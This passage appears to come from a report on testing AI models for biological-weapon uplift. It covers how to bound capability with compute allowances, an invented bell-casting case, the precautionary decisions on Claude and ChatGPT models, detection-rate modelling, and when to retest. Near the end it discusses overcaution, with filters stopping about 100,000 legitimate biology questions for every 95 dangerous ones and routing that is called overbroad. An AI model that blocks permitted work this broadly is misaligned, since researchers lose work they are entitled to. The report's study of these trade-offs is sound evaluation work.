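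Some experts expect laboratories to move in this direction. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, looks two to five years ahead to systems that continuously design molecules, test them and retrain models on the results. It suggests these systems may remove the need for the laboratory expertise that now limits who can turn a computer design into a working biological system. Smith and colleagues expect automated experiments to replace much traditional laboratory work within a few years.

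Current systems are much narrower. Experts interviewed for the scan described cloud laboratories as "monomodular", meaning they automate particular workflows but can't handle the range of tasks a human researcher does. The Ginkgo project ran one workflow thousands of times, with a goal that a machine could measure as brightness. A real project involves many procedures, and each would need its own equipment, materials and measurement. Someone also has to notice problems the instruments don't record.

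Automation also increases the number of experiments more than it shortens each one. Ginkgo's robots could prepare many plates, but each mixture still needed 20 hours. Extra robots save little time when each step depends on the last, as in growing cells, using them and then testing what they produced.

Cheaper computation also won't make the experiments much cheaper. Smith and colleagues report that ingredients and disposable supplies account for most of the cost of experiments in an automated laboratory. The price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall tenfold in a year, but the price of chemicals won't fall with it. A customer of a cloud laboratory also has to send each design to a company that can ask questions or refuse.

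For now, an automated laboratory turns a physical gap into one limited by experiments, with compute as only part of the cost. This is still a real change for an expert group that has such a laboratory and a result it can measure automatically, but it changes very little for a novice with a chatbot and a lab bench.

Evaluators can account for this by varying the number of experiments a model can run as well as the number of tokens. Suppose a model that can't test its advice solves 10% of a set of sourdough problems with 1 million tokens and 12% with 100 million. When it can order ten batches of test loaves, it solves 30% with 1 million tokens and 70% with 100 million. An evaluator who varied only the tokens would see a gain of 2 points and conclude that the model had reached its limit, even though the same increase in tokens adds 40 points when the model can order test loaves.

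## Deciding whether a threshold is crossed

After testing, an evaluator has scores, capability curves and perhaps human trial results, and they rarely all agree. To decide, she needs to know what each result can rule out, how much higher it might have been with more compute or better tools, and what the framework requires if she is still unsure.

### What each result can rule out

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests, which show that a model has crossed a threshold. Rule-in tests have higher pass marks and usually involve human trials, so most of the company's tests are rule-out tests. The same test can sometimes do both jobs:

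| Evidence | Supports "not crossed" if | Supports "crossed" if |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book recall | Almost never, because users can look facts up | Almost never |
| Written troubleshooting | The model scores well below what a useful adviser would need | Novices have shown that they can use advice of this quality |
| Computer tasks | The model fails an essential stage at the actor's full budget | It completes the stage reliably, though this covers only that stage |
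| Expert red-teaming | Experts keep finding errors that would stop the project | Experts find that the model removes a bottleneck |
| Human trial | The whole interval is below the limit | The whole interval is above the limit |

These results shouldn't be averaged. If a project can't succeed without a certain skill, and a well-elicited model clearly lacks it, that failure outweighs high scores on everything else. A large human trial outweighs any written test because it measures how much a model helps people, which is what an uplift threshold describes. A small trial with a wide uncertainty interval deserves much less weight, even though it also tested real people.

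A model that scores below expert level could still cross the threshold. If 5% of amateurs can cast a bronze bell without help, a model crosses the 15-point threshold by raising that to 20%, and mediocre advice might be enough. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand how good advice must be to have that effect, ideally by comparing older models' scores with the results of human trials of those models.

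### How much margin to leave

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. The evaluator can estimate a cautious upper figure by adding three allowances to the score:

1. Compute: multiply the slope of the capability curve at the largest budget tested by the number of tenfold increases between that budget and the actor's.
2. Tools and scaffolds: add the largest gain that a comparable tool produced on a similar model.
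3. Chance: use the upper end of the score's margin of error.

If the upper figure is still below the pass mark, the test supports a verdict of "not crossed". The allowance for compute is safest when it extrapolates only slightly beyond the tested budget, since long projections from small budgets are unreliable. It cannot replace testing with a tool that changes the task completely, such as an automated laboratory.

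Adding the allowances together probably overstates the model's ability, because they are unlikely to all apply in full. This bias is acceptable when the aim is to rule out danger. But an evaluator who wants to prove that a model has crossed the threshold should use only the model's test results.

### An invented case from start to finish

The bell threshold from earlier covers amateurs who have taken one evening class in metalwork and who get eight weeks and up to 20 million tokens each. Its limit is a 15-point rise in the share who cast a flawless bell. The evaluator tests a new model with a cap of 5 million tokens per attempt, because her access ends before she can try 20 million. She uses a version that does not refuse, so refusals can't explain a low score.

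| Test | Score at 5 million tokens | Gain from the last doubling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions about casting faults | 38% (experts: 50%) | 1.5 points | 45% |
| Programs that calculate a bell's shape and cooling | 46% | 6 points | 60% |
| Closed-book questions about alloys | 55% | None | 70% |

She also runs a trial with 60 people in each group. Six succeed with the internet alone (10%) and 11 with the model (18%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to 19.

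The flat result on alloys suggests that longer runs won't help the model recall these facts. But the threshold applies to amateurs with internet access, so the evaluator repeats the questions with a search tool. The score rises to 80%, which means missing facts are not much of a barrier.

On the computer tasks, the score rises 6 points with each doubling of the budget. The actor's budget is four times the cap, or two doublings, which adds about 12 points and brings the score to 58%. Adding a 4-point margin of error takes it to 62%, which is above the pass mark even without allowing for better tools.

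Casting faults matter more, because most amateurs fail at the casting stage. The same calculation adds 3 points for compute and 4 for chance. The model also took the test without photographs, although an amateur could send it some. Photographs added 8 points to an earlier model's score. The upper figure is 53%, which is above the pass mark of 45%, so the test can't rule out that the model would pass.

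The trial doesn't settle the question either. Its interval includes both no effect and an effect above the 15-point limit. The most any participant used was 2 million of the 20 million tokens allowed, so the trial provides little evidence about people who would use them all.

The verdict depends on the rule in the framework:

- Under a precautionary rule, the developer treats the threshold as crossed until evidence rules it out. None of the results does, so it applies the stronger safeguards.
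- Under a proof-of-harm rule, the developer treats the threshold as not crossed until evidence shows that it is. The trial would need an interval entirely above 15 points, so the developer releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.

Neither verdict shows whether the model is dangerous. The developer should publish both the results and the rule it used, so readers can see how much of the verdict comes from each.

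The evaluator should next run the casting-fault questions with photographs and 20 million tokens, the cheapest test that could change the precautionary verdict. Suppose the model scores 39%, with an upper limit of 43%, and its score doesn't rise with more tokens. If the pass mark is sound, the developer can conclude that the model falls short of the threshold, because it advises too poorly at the stage where most amateurs fail. Its rising scores on computer tasks would no longer decide the verdict, because better drawings don't prevent cracks in the casting.

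If the score were 48% instead, she would need a larger trial. With about 150 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would end just below 15 points.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections as a precaution. Its policy then required these protections for models that could significantly help novices, and for any model it had not shown to be far enough below that threshold. The company wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

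The planning trial had between 8 and 10 people per group. The average score was 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Claude Opus 4, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, so the result was within the limit. The company still judged it too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, which was sensible with so few people. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

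The other tests gave mixed results, and Anthropic did not let the reassuring ones offset the worrying ones. On one long virology task, the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as positive evidence of danger. On another it scored 0.72, in the range that called for more testing. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's limit of 27. Outside experts thought the model substantially increased risk at some stages but still made critical errors, and every trial participant's plan contained a critical failure.

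Anthropic had also made part of the decision before it saw these results. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next leading model would have the safeguards even if the need for them was unproven, because it wanted them ready early and expected to learn from using them.

Anthropic considered test-time compute only to a limited extent. It used extended thinking in most tests and took the best of five attempts on the virology tasks. On questions about creative biology, however, it preferred the model's average score of 0.45 to the 0.81 from the best of 30 attempts at each question, because an attacker could not tell which answers were right.

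That reasoning fits a novice well, but Anthropic used these questions to assess the higher threshold, which concerned state programmes with their own experts. Those experts could probably reject some of the wrong answers, so the relevant score may lie between the two figures.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use a computer. The system card, *ChatGPT agent*, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still treated the model as High because earlier models had been close to that level and several small improvements could together be enough to reach it.

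The evidence was mixed here too. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finding errors in laboratory protocols but still scored below the median expert. Seven specialists who tried it thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

OpenAI warned that its scores were a lower bound and that longer runs, which use more test-time compute, could reveal more ability. But the reason it gave for choosing High was the steady improvement between models.

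An accident during outside testing showed how much compute can affect a model's score. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began answering after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds, instead of carrying out long chains of searches and calculations as it had before. It then scored below the older o3 on the affected questions. A tester who had not noticed the change might have concluded that the new model was weaker.

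OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card gives the same precautionary reason for treating that model as High.

### Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models

By June 2026, the harder question was whether models could help experts make new weapons. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the shared model as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but judges that it falls short of CB-2, the threshold for new ones.

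The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but CB-2 requires more than that: the model must be able to replace a rare specialist. Still, this much doubt might have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed under the standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.

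The verdict mattered less in practice than it seems, because Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers that detect biology and chemistry questions and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The summary of the decision doesn't mention token budgets.

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It held the September judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards for the public version. Its stated reason was that the model could not do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

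In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2 but question the compute limit on one automated test, which covers modelling and designing RNA sequences. The model had one million tokens and two hours of tool use, while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to allow more compute, publish scores at several compute budgets or justify the limit.

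Giving the model the same budget as the human participants would still be too little, because Anthropic describes the CB-2 actor as a team with perhaps millions of dollars. At $50 per million tokens, one million dollars would pay for 20,000 runs at the one-million-token cap Anthropic used. The team would need a way to check the answers to use all those runs well, but a single capped run still doesn't represent what the team could do.

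The reviewers' other main complaint was that the verdict depended heavily on a few experts. Fewer than ten may have taken part, and only three assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic had also not reported any outside check of its chemical and biological findings, although it gave outside testers an early version of the model to assess other risks.

### The cost of each mistake

The case for precaution is that a missed danger could be much worse than an unnecessary safeguard. A company can relax a filter within days, but it can't undo an epidemic or recall weights that people have downloaded. In a public post quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that the company couldn't be sure the model was dangerous, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

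A simple calculation shows when this argument succeeds. Let p be the chance that the model crosses the threshold, L the expected harm if it does and the company adds no safeguards, e the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

p × e × L > C

If, for illustration, L is 1,000, C is 10 and e is 50%, the company should add safeguards whenever p is above 2%. In the earlier example of rule-out tests, a model that failed a good test had a 1% chance of being above the threshold, and a model that failed a saturated test had an 11% chance. The company would therefore need extra safeguards to release the model that failed the saturated test, but not the one that failed the good test.

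The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows L. Anyone who assumes a large enough value can justify almost any restriction, however small p is. The time researchers lose to restrictions is also easy to overlook, because each of them loses only a little.

Filters also stop far more legitimate questions than dangerous ones, because dangerous questions are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10 million biology questions are dangerous, and a filter stops 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 legitimate ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5's users are sent to the weaker model for a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions.

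Temporary precautions can also become permanent. In 2025, Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Claude Opus 4 did not need them. A year later, it reported using the ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent leading models. More capable models may well have justified this, but if a developer must rule out danger before removing safeguards, they will stay in place whenever its tests are too weak to rule it out.

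Supporters of precaution often accept part of this objection. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for taking precautions with ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence, but asks whether the safeguards can prevent misuse while supporting beneficial work. Anthropic says false alarms are inevitable and lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of its classifiers.

Both sides have reason to prefer narrow safeguards, which reduce C without giving up much protection. Passing a question to an older model hinders a researcher less than refusing it, and exempting a vetted laboratory hinders its work even less. A precautionary rule is therefore easiest to defend when the safeguards are narrow and reversible, and the company has named the test result that would lead it to lift them. If the only available safeguard is to withhold a model from everyone, the company should need stronger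 evidence before doing so.

### How testers can detect a crossing too late

A company can follow a good rule and still act late if its tests miss the crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give each part of the scale a sensitivity, r, which measures how well the tests cover it. If the threshold is y* and the AI system has really reached level y, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

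exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

Only tests between the threshold and the system's true level can reveal the crossing. Easier tests don't show that it has crossed, and the system fails harder ones. For a system that has reached level 10, the formula gives these results, which match the ones in the paper:

| Threshold | Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing |
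|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 throughout | e^(−2.5), or 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | e^(−0.9), or 41% |
| 8 | 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | e^(−0.2), or 82% |

The tests in the second row are as good as those in the first until slightly beyond the threshold, but they are five times as likely to miss the crossing. Better tests also give earlier warning. If danger rises by one level per time step, quadrupling the sensitivity in the first row cuts the average delay before detection from about 1.5 steps to 0.5.

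A low token cap could create the same weakness as in the second row. The hardest tasks usually need the most tokens, so the cap reduces sensitivity most at the top of the scale. Repeating the test at the same cap would do little to fix this.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near a system's current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. Errors build up when testers test only near the current level, and those who test only at the threshold get no warning that a system is approaching it. Bova and colleagues also find that the longer testers wait to build good tests, the more they must spend in a short time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

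The model is useful for planning, but not for estimating the risk of missing a real crossing. In it, all danger lies on one scale and tests never raise false alarms. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that real test results are hard to convert into sensitivities.

Outside testers do face these shortages of time and access. In July 2026, they told Axios that they sometimes had days with a new model instead of weeks, and that several testers often shared one connection with a usage limit. Suppose a full set of tests needs 10 billion tokens and the connection handles 2 million a minute. One tester could finish in about three and a half days, but five testers with equal shares would each need more than 17. With only a week of access, the five would have to use fewer tasks, fewer runs or a smaller token budget.

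Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, blames developers' control over access. Companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin while a model is still in training. That would give testers more time, though they would have to repeat the important tests on the finished model.

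### When to test again

A verdict applies to a model with particular tools at a particular price. Musheno's article for CSIS recommends that government agencies buying advanced models require regular tests, with a new assessment after any material change in performance. For a capability threshold, the developer can list the changes in advance:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The actor's money buys several times as many tokens | Tasks on which the score was still rising |
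| A better scaffold or a longer reasoning setting appears | A sample of every kind of task the model failed |
| The model gains search, a simulator or a specialised design tool | Tasks it failed because it lacked facts or a way to check its work |
| Users can connect it to an automated laboratory | Troubleshooting, with experimental results returned to the model |
| Someone publishes or steals the weights | A version without refusals and with further training |
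| A new human trial reports its results | The pass marks that link test scores to uplift |

The bell example shows how to set a price trigger for retesting. At $14 per million tokens, the amateur's 20 million tokens cost $280. If the price falls to $3.50, the same money buys 80 million. At 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens, that could add another 12 points on the computer tasks, enough to justify a new test. Retesting on the closed-book questions could wait, since their curve was flat.

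The evaluator can retest a model without repeating everything by keeping a small, private set of tasks that it narrowly failed and running those first. If the model now passes several of them, she repeats the full tests, and if the bottleneck skill has improved, she plans another human trial.

A fixed date for reassessment is a useful backstop, because a developer may not notice when users build a better scaffold or connect a new tool. A model that narrowly missed a threshold should be reassessed soon, perhaps after three months. If a model failed an essential task by a wide margin and barely improved with more test-time compute, reassessment could wait a year, unless one of the listed changes happens first.
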